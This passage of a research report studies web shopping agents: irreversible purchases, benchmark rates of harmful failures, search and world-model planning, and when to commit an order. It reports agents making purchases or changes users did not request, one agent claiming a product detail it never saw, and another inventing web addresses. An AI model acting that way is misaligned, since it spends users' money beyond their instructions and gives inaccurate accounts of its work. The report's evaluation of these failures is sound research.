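*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this idea to groups of language-model agents that plan together, and adds checks that their plans are valid. *Atomix* (2026) labels each action with what it affects, its class of effect, an idempotency key and, where possible, instructions for compensating. It finalizes an action only once no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive. In the kettle example, such a program could hold back "Place order" until another agent had finished changing the address.

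These designs suit a company that controls its own systems. On somebody else's website, they have several weaknesses:

- The remedy may not exist. No program can cancel a ticket if the seller refuses.
- The remedy may have no dependable interface. Cancelling may involve a form, a chat with customer service or a phone call, so the agent needs the same error-prone skills that caused the trouble.
- The shop has to cooperate. An idempotency key does nothing if the shop ignores it, and an order that the agent's program is holding back doesn't reserve the stock or the price.
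- Other people act in the meantime. If the agent cancels one seat to book a better one and the second booking fails, somebody else may already have taken the first.

A more basic limitation is that a saga starts compensating only when something reports a failure. If the agent orders a one-litre kettle by mistake, the shop accepts the order, the payment goes through and the program has no reason to cancel anything. SagaLLM's validation is meant to catch errors in plans, but for a purchase it would have to compare the order with the user's request, which the agent should have done before ordering.

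### How often agents change the wrong thing

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced Amazon-Bench, a set of 400 tasks on the live Amazon site, in *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains*. They call a failure benign if the agent doesn't finish the task but leaves the account unchanged, and harmful if the agent makes a change the user didn't want, such as adding the wrong item to the cart, editing an address or buying something.

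In tests of seven agents, running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, harmful failures made up between 4% and 9% of all runs. The rate was much higher on tasks such as adding a product to the cart or buying it.

| Type of task | Runs that failed | Runs with a harmful failure | Share of failures that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a product | 30–63% | 2–9% | 5–18% |
| Acting on a product | 36–60% | 13–23% | 28–43% |

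Each range runs from the lowest of the seven agents to the highest. The agents failed about as often on both types of task, but a failure was much more likely to change the account when the task was to act on a product. This is consistent with the idea that the same sort of mistake has lasting effects in write tasks.

Amazon-Bench counts some easily reversed mistakes as harmful. In one case, a user asked for one Coach shoulder bag in the cart. The agent clicked "Add to cart" in the search results, didn't notice that this had worked, and clicked it again on the product page. Removing the second bag takes one click, and the mistake is reversible by Zhai and colleagues' definitions, but Amazon-Bench puts it in the same category as buying the wrong bag. The rates therefore measure how often agents made unwanted changes, including ones that wouldn't have cost the user money.

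The verdicts are also uncertain because GPT-4o assigned them. People agreed with it on 92.5% of the 120 runs they checked, but the 7.5% disagreement rate is about as large as the rate of harmful failures. The tested models date from early 2025, so current agents probably do better.

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. The experts judged, among other things, whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. The paper doesn't give a total, but its other figures imply that the experts found such actions in 72 of the 1,106 runs in the main test set, or 6.5%. This is close to the Amazon-Bench rates, though it includes actions that could have caused side effects whether or not they did, and many of the tasks didn't involve shopping.

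Language models were very poor at finding these 72 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision (the share of flagged runs that were real cases), at only 14.1%. It found 32 of the 72 and wrongly flagged about 195 others. GPT-4o found 66, but it flagged more than three-quarters of all the runs. Its precision was 7.7%, compared with 6.5% for flagging runs at random.

On this evidence, a second model that reviews a finished run is a weak safeguard against side effects. Veer's much better results with unwanted donations are consistent with this, because Veer runs on a newer model and checks each action against the user's request before the agent takes it. The judges had the agent's actions and reasoning but only a limited view of the pages, and they had to answer a vague question.

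People may also disagree about what counts as a side effect. In *Agents on a LEASH*, Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026) point out that unwanted actions range from opening a harmless menu to submitting a form with wrong data, and that it isn't clear how to weight them. They consider a standard benchmark for side effects an open problem. They tested Comet, Perplexity's web agent, on a copy they built of a journal's submission site, because a wrong click on the real one could have rejected somebody's paper. In one of three runs, Comet made up six web addresses and tried to visit them.

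### Refunds and card disputes in late 2026

When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user's best option is usually the shop's ordinary returns policy. Disputing the charge with the bank is less likely to work. In the United States, federal rules let cardholders challenge unauthorized charges and certain billing errors, but if the user authorized an agent that then misunderstood the request, the user may have to pay, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* (October 2026). From the bank's point of view, the cardholder allowed the purchase, and Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) compares the situation to lending a card to someone who buys the wrong thing.

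The user has a good case for disputing the charge if the shop charges twice for one kettle, but probably not if the agent orders two kettles, because both orders are genuine. Products that ask the user to approve each purchase may prevent some of these mistakes, but the approval presumably makes it harder to argue later that the charge was unauthorized.

A bank may know what an agent spent but often can't tell what the shopper authorized. Panellists discussed this problem at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

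American Express has gone furthest towards covering such mistakes. In April, it announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). Only eligible customers qualify, and the agent has to send American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. An agent that only types a card number into a checkout page would not meet these conditions. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* said the company would offer this protection "in the future", while Kiplinger wrote in November that it was the only card provider offering such protection.

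### Most purchases can be returned

One could object that this overstates how much irreversibility matters. Shops take back most ordinary goods, and online shopping works even though people often order the wrong size.

This is largely right for the kettle. Suppose one order in seven contains an error, as in the earlier calculation, and returning a kettle costs $8 in postage. Errors then cost an average of about $1.15 per order, and the returns take some time. Many people would accept that to avoid shopping for kettles themselves. With a $400 non-refundable ticket, the same error rate could cost up to $57 per order, and few people would use such an agent. How much irreversibility matters depends mostly on what the agent is buying.

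Returns also require somebody to notice the mistake in time. A kettle of the wrong size is obvious when it arrives, but a protection plan or a free trial that has turned into a subscription can go unnoticed for months because nothing is delivered. Many write tasks aren't purchases, so a return can't undo a mistake such as sending a job application with the wrong employment history.

The objection does weaken one part of the four-premise argument. The agent can't fully undo a purchase, but for returnable goods this doesn't matter much. Easy returns reduce the loss from a failed purchase without making failure less likely. A user who wanted a 1.7-litre kettle and received a one-litre one loses little by returning it, but still has to buy the right one.

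## Planning ahead when the final step cannot be tried out

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, and the product page has a "Buy now" button next to "Add to cart". An agent that picks whichever action seems to bring it closest to its goal may well press "Buy now". In many online shops, that button immediately places an order with whatever quantity, address and delivery option the shop has filled in. If the quantity was set to two, the agent has ordered two kettles, and only the shop can cancel the order.

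Most web agents choose their actions one page at a time. An agent that plans ahead works out where an action leads before committing to it. It can try the action and go back if the result is bad, or predict the result without acting.

### Trying an action and going back

In a tree search, the agent's starting page is the root of a tree, and each action is a branch leading to another page. The agent follows one branch, looks at the result, goes back to try another, and then chooses the best path it has found. Chess programs search in much the same way, but they can undo any move they try.

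Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, showed that this helps on realistic websites. Their agent repeats four steps:

1. Go to the page with the highest score on a waiting list, which at first holds only the current page.
2. Ask the model 20 times whether the task is complete there. Each "yes" counts as 1, each "not yet, but on track" as 0.5 and each "no" as 0. The average is the page's score.
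3. If the score is high enough, or the agent has already examined 20 pages, stop and return to the best page so far.
4. Otherwise, ask the model 20 times for the next action and try the five most common suggestions. Add the resulting pages to the waiting list, with the score of the page they came from.

The search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on websites that researchers host themselves, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, where the tasks also involve images. The search can take up to 20 times as many calls to the model.

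The gain also depends on how well the model judges a page. On a sample of 200 tasks, success rose from 24.5% to 37.0% with the model as judge, and to 43.5% when the search used the benchmark's own scoring. A shop offers no such scoring, so a purchasing agent has to rely on the model's judgement.

A browser's back button can lose the text that the agent has typed and its position on the page. Koh and colleagues therefore went back by resetting the whole website and replaying the clicks that led to the page they wanted. Researchers can do this with a website they host, but a customer can't reset a live shop. Replaying the clicks without a reset repeats their effects. For example, an agent that returned to the cart by replaying the first eleven steps of the kettle errand would press "Add to cart" a second time.

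Koh and colleagues acknowledged that an agent on a real site would have to avoid trying out destructive actions such as placing an order. They suggested training a classifier to recognize such actions, or simulating their effects.

### How WebOperator searches

WebOperator, the agent built by Dihan and colleagues, was designed for sites that nobody can reset. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes up to three actions, each from a slightly different prompt. The program rejects any that can't work, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates.
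2. The model scores each action by how far it would advance a checklist of subgoals. It does this before the agent acts, whereas the earlier search scored pages that the agent had already reached.
3. The program guesses which actions are destructive, meaning that they would change persistent state. It flags most button clicks and any text entry that ends with the Enter key. It doesn't flag links, or buttons with labels such as "Back" and "Search".
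4. The agent generally takes safe actions first. It considers a destructive one when no safe ones remain, when the list of untried actions gets too long, or when the list contains more than one destructive action.
5. If the chosen action belongs to an earlier page, the program tests the way back in a second browser tab. It loads the nearest earlier page that has its own address and survives a refresh, then repeats the few remaining clicks. Before each one, it compares the page with a stored copy. If they don't match, it closes the tab and picks another action.
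6. After an action, the program checks its guess against the type of request the browser sent.
7. If the action was destructive, the program discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current one. The stored pages describe a site that no longer exists, for example one where the cart was still empty.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks, and 24.4% when it was limited to five steps per task. It backtracked at least once in about 40% of its successful runs.

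Dihan and colleagues also added the parts one at a time on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 155 tasks.

| Version of the agent | All 155 tasks | The 45 shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 47.7% | 46.7% |
| Better proposals, but no search | 54.8% | 53.3% |
| Plain tree search added | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Handling of destructive actions and faster returns added | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Rules for choosing the next action added | 58.7% | 57.8% |
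| Second tab added (complete version) | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Plain tree search made the agent slightly worse. Recognizing destructive actions didn't help until the program also had rules for when to take them. The complete agent solved eight more tasks overall than the version without search, but both solved 24 of the 45 shopping tasks. These differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

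WebOperator's score was achieved with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. The agent could also look up examples from earlier runs on the WebArena sites, help it wouldn't have at an unfamiliar shop. On 129 tasks on live websites, it scored 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for an agent without tree search, but only one of those tasks was on Amazon.

### Where the rules would misjudge a checkout

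WebOperator's rules suit a site where the agent is signed in and important actions have ordinary buttons. Real checkouts vary more.

| Action | Guess before the click | Verdict after the click | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing "Sort", if the site sends a POST request | Destructive | Destructive | The products appear in a different order |
| Pressing "Add to cart" while signed in | Destructive | Destructive | The agent can remove the item with a click |
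| Pressing "Place order" while signed in | Destructive | Destructive | The order is binding |
| Clicking "Place order" when it is coded as a link | Safe | Destructive | The order is binding |
| Pressing "Place order" as a guest | Safe | Destructive | The order is binding |

The last two rows show the serious mistakes. The program treats every action as non-destructive when the visitor isn't signed in, although many shops let guests order. It would detect the error only after the order had gone through.

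The opposite mistake, flagging a harmless action, is more common but less harmful. The check after the click confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the program had flagged. On a live site, the check may still confirm too many, because trackers and routine queries send the same types of request as irreversible actions, as ClawBench's data showed. Unless the program filters out these requests, it could discard its earlier pages after a harmless click and lose the ability to go back.

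Using a second tab doesn't protect the cart either, because both tabs normally share a login and a cart. If the program repeats "Add to cart" in the second tab, the extra kettle appears in both. Comparing the pages may reveal the extra kettle but doesn't remove it.

Later systems have similar gaps. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes TESSARA, a program that writes automated tests for websites. TESSARA never goes back past a form submission or a payment and instead makes a new plan from the current page. However, its rules are based on the type of page element and treat clicking a link as reversible, which is reasonable for most links but not for one that places an order.

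### Letting the model decide when to go back

The two search agents above use scores to decide which page to visit next. This can make them jump between pages too often, because a page on the right path often looks unpromising until the agent is nearly finished. For instance, the kettle's cart page doesn't show that the order can arrive by Friday.

In *WebRollback* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the model itself decides after each action whether to continue or go back. To go back, it picks any earlier step, and the browser reloads that page's address. The agent can therefore undo several wrong steps at once.

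On 100 tasks on live websites, GPT-4o completed 38.5% without search, 32.8% with the score-based method and 43.5% with WebRollback. The score-based agent went back an average of 7.0 times per task, twice as often as WebRollback. Two open models also did better with WebRollback than without search, by 2 to 6 percentage points. The score-based method had helped on WebArena but lowered GPT-4o's completion rate here, so a search method that works on WebArena may not work as well on live sites.

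Reloading an address takes the agent back to the product page but leaves the wrong kettle in the cart. Zhang and colleagues say that payments and emails need separate handling. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026), which splits a task into a tree of subtasks, also goes back by loading a stored address.

### Predicting a click instead of making it

A world model is a model that predicts how an action will change its surroundings. For a web agent, it can be the same language model with a different prompt, asked to describe the page that would follow a click. If o is the current page and a is a possible action, the world model W produces a predicted page:

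ô = W(o, a)

The agent predicts the page each possible action would lead to, scores these pages, and takes the action with the best score. If a simulated action turns out to be a mistake, the agent has used only computing time.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced this method for web agents in a system called WebDreamer, which performed competitively with tree search and was four to five times as efficient. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes the trade-off between looking further ahead and the computation required, which grows quickly. With five possible actions on each page, looking one step ahead takes five predictions, while looking three steps ahead takes 155.

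WebDreamer always takes one of the actions it has considered, even if all of them look bad. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a way to reject them all. A judge model scores each predicted result 0, 0.5 or 1. If no action scores high enough, the agent uses the judge's reasons to propose new ones. After a limited number of rounds, it takes the action with the best score, even if that score is still too low. That may be acceptable when setting a search filter, but an agent about to press "Place order" should stop instead.

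Giving the world model instructions for the site can also improve its predictions. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had the model look up relevant tutorials before predicting several steps ahead. The table compares both methods with WebDreamer and with an agent that makes no predictions.

| Study | Model and benchmark | No prediction | WebDreamer | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-Plus, VisualWebArena | 22.7% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
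| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-Plus, Online-Mind2Web | 12.7% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 28.9% | 31.9% | 34.6% |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 28.5% | 31.2% | 38.5% |

Correcting actions produced only four more successes than WebDreamer on each benchmark. Tutorials helped more, but Mei and colleagues chose tasks that they could find tutorials for. Shops publish plenty of help pages, but few explain that opening the list of sellers resets the selected kettle size.

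### How accurate the predictions are

Before building their system, Mei and colleagues tested whether language models understand what a click will do. Given a page, an action and two possible next pages, three models picked the right one 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to plan a whole task without tutorials, 50% to 65% of the plans matched the correct procedure. With tutorials, 85% to 95% matched, though this test had only 40 examples.

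Small errors accumulate when a model predicts one page from another predicted page. The kettle's seller, chosen at step 7, affects the order summary at step 18. If a model predicted each of the next eleven steps correctly 86% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole sequence right about 19% of the time. In practice, WebDreamer's results stopped improving when it looked more than two steps ahead, and those of the version with tutorials stopped improving beyond three.

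*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) reports worse results on a harder test. A model described the page that an action would produce, and a judge used only this description to choose between the real result and the result of a different action on the same page. GPT-4o's descriptions led to the right choice 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. A small model trained to make its descriptions distinguishable reached 80.8%.

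The trained model also helped an agent complete tasks. GPT-4o completed 13.9% of WebArena-Lite's tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it chose from five, and 28.5% when it also saw the trained model's predictions for each. Choosing from several actions accounted for more than half of the improvement. GPT-4o completed 47.7% of a similar set of tasks in WebOperator's plain loop, so the surrounding software mattered even more.

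Information the shop hasn't shown is particularly hard for a world model to predict. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), another survey, recommends predicting the outcome of calls to APIs and databases because those calls change hidden state. But the model has the least evidence about that state. It may predict a delivery charge, because shops often add one, but not that this shop charges $6.

### When agents had a perfect simulator

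In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do much better when their predictions are always right. In two grid games, a navigation task and a robot-arm task, the agent could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real.

Many agents rarely used the copy, and most did no better with it.

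| Model | Runs in which it used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Of the nine models tested, two improved, one stayed the same and six got worse. Requiring agents to use the simulator before every action reduced success further. Runs with more simulations also tended to fail more, perhaps because agents run more simulations when a task is hard.

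Qian and colleagues attribute this to the agents' poor decisions about what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to stop planning. Agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess instead of comparing alternatives. A shopping agent could make the same mistake by simulating only whether "Place order" will buy the kettle in the cart, which it will even if the kettle is the wrong one. It would learn more by predicting the result of ordering each of two sizes and comparing both results with the request.

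These results suggest that better predictions won't be enough if the agent can't use them well. But they don't refute the methods in the previous table. None of the tasks involved websites, and WebDreamer's program runs the predictions itself, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to use them. Access to the simulator also helped GPT-5 in FrozenLake, a game in which one wrong move can drop the player through the ice. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, even though it used the simulator in only a fifth of the runs.

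### Planning the kettle order

When buying the kettle, trial and error works best for facts that the shop shows before payment. The agent can open each seller's offer to find the delivery date, or select the office and then compare delivery options. It can switch between options as often as it wants, as long as it leaves the right one selected.

Predictions work best for actions whose usual effects are well known. A model trained on many shopping sites should be able to predict, without pressing the button, that "Buy now" may skip the cart. It is much less likely to predict the total accurately. With only 60 cents left in the budget, a small error in tax or delivery would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the kettle is affordable.

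| What the agent needs to know | Trying it and going back | Predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Which seller can deliver by Friday | Yes, by opening each offer | Only if it has already seen the dates |
| Whether "Buy now" orders immediately | Only by risking an order | Often, from experience of other shops |
| The total on the order summary | Yes, by going through checkout | Roughly |
| Whether opening the seller list resets the size | Yes, by checking afterwards | Probably not |
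| A fee that first appears after payment | No | Only as a guess |
| Whether the kettle will really arrive on Thursday | No | Only as a guess |

Suppose the shop adds a $2 handling fee. If the fee is on the order summary, the agent can go that far, see that the total is $61.40, and stop. If the fee first appears on the confirmation page, the agent has to place the order to see it. The agent could learn from a world model that some shops add late fees, but not whether this shop will. The same problem arises if the bank charges a fee for a foreign purchase and neither the shop nor the bank mentions it beforehand.

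Combining the methods would cover more cases. An agent could explore the live site up to the order summary and use predictions only for clicks that might be binding. It would have to recognize those clicks in advance, which WebOperator's rules don't always do. Exploring also has side effects. To compare two sellers at checkout, the agent has to empty the cart in between, and if it doesn't, the user could end up with two kettles.

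### Whether newer models need added search

Better models have improved agents' scores more than added planning has. Mei and colleagues ran a second test on OSWorld tasks for which they had no ready-made tutorials, so they generated tutorials from recordings of other tasks.

| Model | No prediction | WebDreamer | Predictions with generated tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.3% | 30.9% | 35.7% |
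| Claude 4 Sonnet | 35.8% | 34.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.8% | 46.4% | 49.3% |

Replacing the oldest model with the newest added 13.6 percentage points, while predictions with tutorials added 3.5 points for each model. Predictions without tutorials made little difference and lowered the score for two of the three models. The benefit of tutorials didn't shrink as the models improved, so tutorials may still help a stronger model by supplying information it lacks about the software.

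The gap is even larger on Online-Mind2Web, where the agent with action correction scored 16.0% and Browser Use's table gives 93% for GPT-5.4. The two results come from different judges and different software, but a better search method is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large. GPT-5.4 also got perfect checkout scores in WebMall without added tree search.

The best models of late 2026 can therefore probably plan an ordinary checkout well enough without a separate search program. This is an inference, since all the comparisons above between agents with and without added planning used models from 2025 or earlier. They also measured how many tasks agents completed, not how often agents placed a wrong order that planning could have prevented.

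Models may also learn to do the search themselves. In *TreeFlex* (2026), a model works on part of a task, saves the result as a node in a tree, and then decides whether to continue or resume from an earlier node. It learns when to explore widely and when to follow one path, without a fixed rule. Each node has to contain everything needed to resume from that point. This is feasible for files on the agent's own computer, but an agent in a live shop can't save the stock, the price or an order it has already placed.

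## Deciding when to commit and when to ask the user

At step 18 of the kettle errand, the agent sees the order summary and can still stop without buying. Whether it should press "Place order" depends on how likely the order is to be correct, how much the user gains if it is, and how much the user loses if it isn't.

### A threshold for pressing the button

Suppose a right purchase is worth B to the user, a wrong one costs L after any refund, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the order is right with probability p, placing it is worth, on average,

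pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when

p > L/(B + L)

so the agent should commit only if its chance of being right exceeds that threshold.

For the kettle, say B is $10, mostly the time the user saves, and L is $15, with $8 for postage and $7 for the trouble. L excludes the kettle's price because the shop refunds it. The threshold is 15/25, or 60%. For a non-refundable flight, say a right booking is worth $20 to the user and a wrong one wastes $400. The threshold is then 400/420, or about 95%.

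An agent that gets each of eight entries right 98% of the time produces a correct order about 85% of the time. Its kettle orders would be worth an average of $6.25 each, while its flight bookings would lose an average of $43 each, so by this rule it should buy kettles but not flights.

Doing nothing can also cost the user money. If the fare is about to rise by $50, waiting costs the user $50. The rise also adds $50 to the loss from a wrong booking, because the user then has to buy the right ticket at the higher fare. Together, these changes lower the threshold for booking the flight to about 85% (400/470).

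### When another check is worth its cost

An agent that isn't sure an order is right can check again before it commits. Suppose the check always reveals whether the order is right, and the agent drops the order if it's wrong. If the agent would otherwise have bought, the check avoids the loss L from a wrong order, which has probability 1 − p, so the check is worth up to (1 − p)L. If the agent would otherwise have done nothing, the check lets it gain the benefit B from a right order, which has probability p, so the check is worth up to pB.

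| Purchase | Chance that the order is right | Without a check, the agent should | Most that a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 85% | Buy | $2.25 |
| Kettle | 98% | Buy | $0.30 |
| Flight | 85% | Not buy | $17.00 |
| Flight | 98% | Buy | $8.00 |

Reopening the cart is nearly always worthwhile because it takes a few seconds and costs a fraction of a cent, but it may not be worth interrupting the user in a meeting to ask about a kettle.

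Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the agent's order has an 85% chance of being right, and a second model catches half of the wrong orders but also rejects one right order in ten. For the kettle, the check would save about $1.13 per order by blocking wrong purchases and lose $0.85 by blocking right ones, so it would be worth only 28 cents. A flight order that passed would be right 91% of the time, which is still below the threshold. The agent shouldn't buy the flight even if the second model approves it, so the check would be worth nothing. If the second model instead caught 90% of the wrong orders, a flight order that passed would be right 98% of the time, and the check would be worth $9.30.

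Asking the user can be worth more than a check, because the agent may learn from the answer both that the order is wrong and how to fix it. For the kettle at 85%, this raises the value from $2.25 to $3.75.

The rule's weak point is p, which the agent can only estimate from what it has seen. An agent that has the one-litre kettle in its cart but believes it has the 1.7-litre one will overestimate p. The rule helps determine how careful an agent needs to be, but an agent that applies it with a bad estimate of p will still buy the wrong things.

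### Finding the item and finishing the task

Most benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded, not whether it acted too soon. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WEBSTEP, a benchmark for tracking what an agent knew when it acted. It has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites, including a shop, a food delivery service, an accommodation site and an email program.

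Each site runs on a simple model of states and actions. The pages look ordinary to the agent, but every click that matters to the task goes through this model, which then redraws the page. This gives the researchers an exact record of which products the agent opened and which details it saw, without manual annotation.

Every task has one right item. In many tasks, the program also adds up to three near-identical items, which look the same in the search results and differ only in a detail on the product page, such as the seller or the warranty. The agent has 50 turns to find the right item and take the final action, which Chung and colleagues call the commit. They use the word more broadly than usual, to cover starring an email as well as placing an order.

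They split success into finding the item and finishing the task. An agent has found the item if the last item page it opened before its first commit was the right one. It has finished if it then completes the task correctly.

| Agent | Found the item | Finished, once it had found the item | Succeeded overall | Relevant details seen before committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 96.3% |
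| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% | 89.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% | 80.3% |
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% | 76.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% | 79.5% |

For the two strongest agents, finding the item was slightly harder than finishing the task across all ten sites, but finishing was harder in the shop. Claude found the right product in 98.9% of the 180 shopping tasks but finished only 83.7% of those, so it had found the product in about 29 of its 31 failures. GPT-5.4 found the product in 95.6% of the tasks and finished 82.6% of those. For both agents, the shop had the lowest finishing rate of the ten sites, followed by food delivery.

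In WebMall, by contrast, GPT-5.4 completed every checkout once it had the right product, but it was working from a text version of the page. With screenshots alone, as in WEBSTEP, it completed 79% of WebMall's cart and checkout tasks, close to its WEBSTEP result. Screenshots can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also received a list of the page's buttons and fields in WEBSTEP and finished hardly more often. Claude ended 99% of its shopping runs with the kind of action the task required, which suggests that it usually reached the last button but had already gotten something else wrong.

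WEBSTEP's shop has a checkout page but takes no payment, and many of the shopping tasks end when the agent adds a product to the cart. The sites are also simpler than real ones, because stock never sells out, logins never expire and there are no personalized recommendations. The results are therefore much more informative about how agents choose an item and decide that they're finished than about how they spend money.

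### Committing too early and too late

To find out where runs go wrong, Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task. They found the last state the two runs shared and compared what the agents did next. If the agent in the failed run committed there while the other kept looking, they call the error a premature commit. If the agent in the successful run committed while the other carried on, they call it a delayed commit. In the remaining cases, neither agent committed, and the one in the failed run took a wrong step, most often opening the wrong item's page.

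When agents committed prematurely, they had usually failed to open an item's page or to move on to other pages of the site. A search was the missing action in only 1–3% of the two strongest agents' premature commits, compared with 10–16% for the three small models. The strong agents had found the candidates but hadn't looked at them closely enough.

In one shopping task, UI-TARS had to find a dress with a two-year warranty. It opened the first plausible dress, added it to the cart without scrolling down to the specifications, and stopped. Its reasoning included the claim that the dress had a two-year warranty, although nothing it had viewed on the page showed this. Its estimate of the probability that the dress met the requirement was presumably close to 100%.

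Committing too late can make an agent fail the task as well as waste time. GPT-5.4 spent 64% of its extra actions opening more items and 32% on further searches, and the runs still failed. Continued browsing gives an agent more chances to end up with a different product and uses up its 50 turns.

However, the labels depend on hindsight. If one agent commits on little evidence and happens to be right, another that sensibly keeps checking from the same point and later fails is labeled as having delayed.

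How much an agent should look before acting also depends on the stakes, which WEBSTEP's comparison leaves out. In an email task, GPT-5.4 opened messages in three threads and took 14 actions before starring the right one. UI-TARS searched for the key phrase and starred the message in three actions. UI-TARS's approach was better because a wrong star takes one click to remove. The same haste with the dress was a small mistake, since the agent could still have removed it from the cart. Acting that quickly on a non-refundable ticket could have cost the user $400.

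### Products that look the same

Near-identical items made the right choice harder for every agent.

| Agent | One look-alike | Two look-alikes | Three look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 87.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2% | 65.2% | 51.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.3% |
| Fara-7B | 64.1% | 41.9% | 32.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 34.5% | 32.3% |
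| Picking one of the group at random | 50% | 33% | 25% |

With three look-alikes, the small models did only somewhat better than an agent that found the group and picked one at random. The strong agents still did well, but even Claude made the wrong choice about one time in ten.

If two kettles look the same in the search results and only one is right, p is 50%, which is below the threshold even for a returnable kettle. Opening one product page takes a single click and can raise p to nearly 100%. An agent should almost never commit while such a quick check remains.

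An agent can also stop checking once it has its answer. Chung and colleagues praise a run in which UI-TARS had to find a camping product that weighed 0.3 pounds. The first product it opened weighed 0.3 pounds, but it still opened the other two, which weighed 2.5 and 3.8 pounds, before going back to add the first to the cart. These extra checks were harmless, though they could have changed the choice only if another product had also weighed 0.3 pounds.

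### What the user hasn't said

WEBSTEP's tasks state every requirement, but shoppers often don't. The kettle request left out the seller and the card, and a request for a television may leave out nearly everything that matters.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains 662 tasks, built from real Amazon products and reviews, in which the agent has to collect the requirements itself. Some are in the request, some in a profile that the agent has to look up, and some come out only if the agent asks the right question. It then has to choose a single product within 100 tool calls. The best of seven models got 57.1% of the tasks right, and the models met hidden requirements less often than stated ones.

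In November 2026, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 models from 12 companies on 15 shopping trips for products such as televisions, laptops and personal care appliances. Each model attempted each trip three times, for a total of 990 runs. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the shopper was another agent with a list of needs, only some of which it volunteered. A shopper might mention a relative's favourite brand but not the budget, the child's games console or the video format of the family's recordings. To pass, the model had to uncover every requirement and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable.

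The agents passed 57.2% of the runs overall, from 28.9% for the worst agent to 82.2% for the best. Roberts reports that agents running on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse tied for first, a Claude agent came next at 76%, and an OpenAI agent was sixth at 64%. Each agent had 45 runs, so Claude trailed first place by about three runs, and the order at the top could easily change in a repeat.

An agent that succeeds 82% of the time clears the threshold for a returnable kettle but not for the flight. This comparison is rough, because the threshold applies to each order and an average hides the difference between easy and hard trips. Agents passed all three attempts at the same trip 34.2% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, the figure would be 19%. This suggests that some failures come from trips that were too hard for a given agent, but much of the failure is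 still due to chance differences between attempts.

The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The scoring accounts for part of this gap, because an agent that didn't uncover a requirement failed even if it bought a suitable television. This rule keeps lucky guesses from counting, but it also makes the scores lower than the share of shoppers who would have been happy with the result.

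More worryingly, 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. These made up about 23% of all runs. In the remaining failures, the agent bought nothing. Visa's pass rate counts both kinds of failure equally, but the user loses only B from a missed purchase and L from a wrong one. The agents that bought could have asked another question or declined to buy. Instead, they bought a product that didn't meet the requirements they had identified, or bought before uncovering all the requirements.

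Visa sells services for purchases by agents, so it has an interest in presenting trust as a problem it can help solve. It hasn't yet tested checkout or payment.

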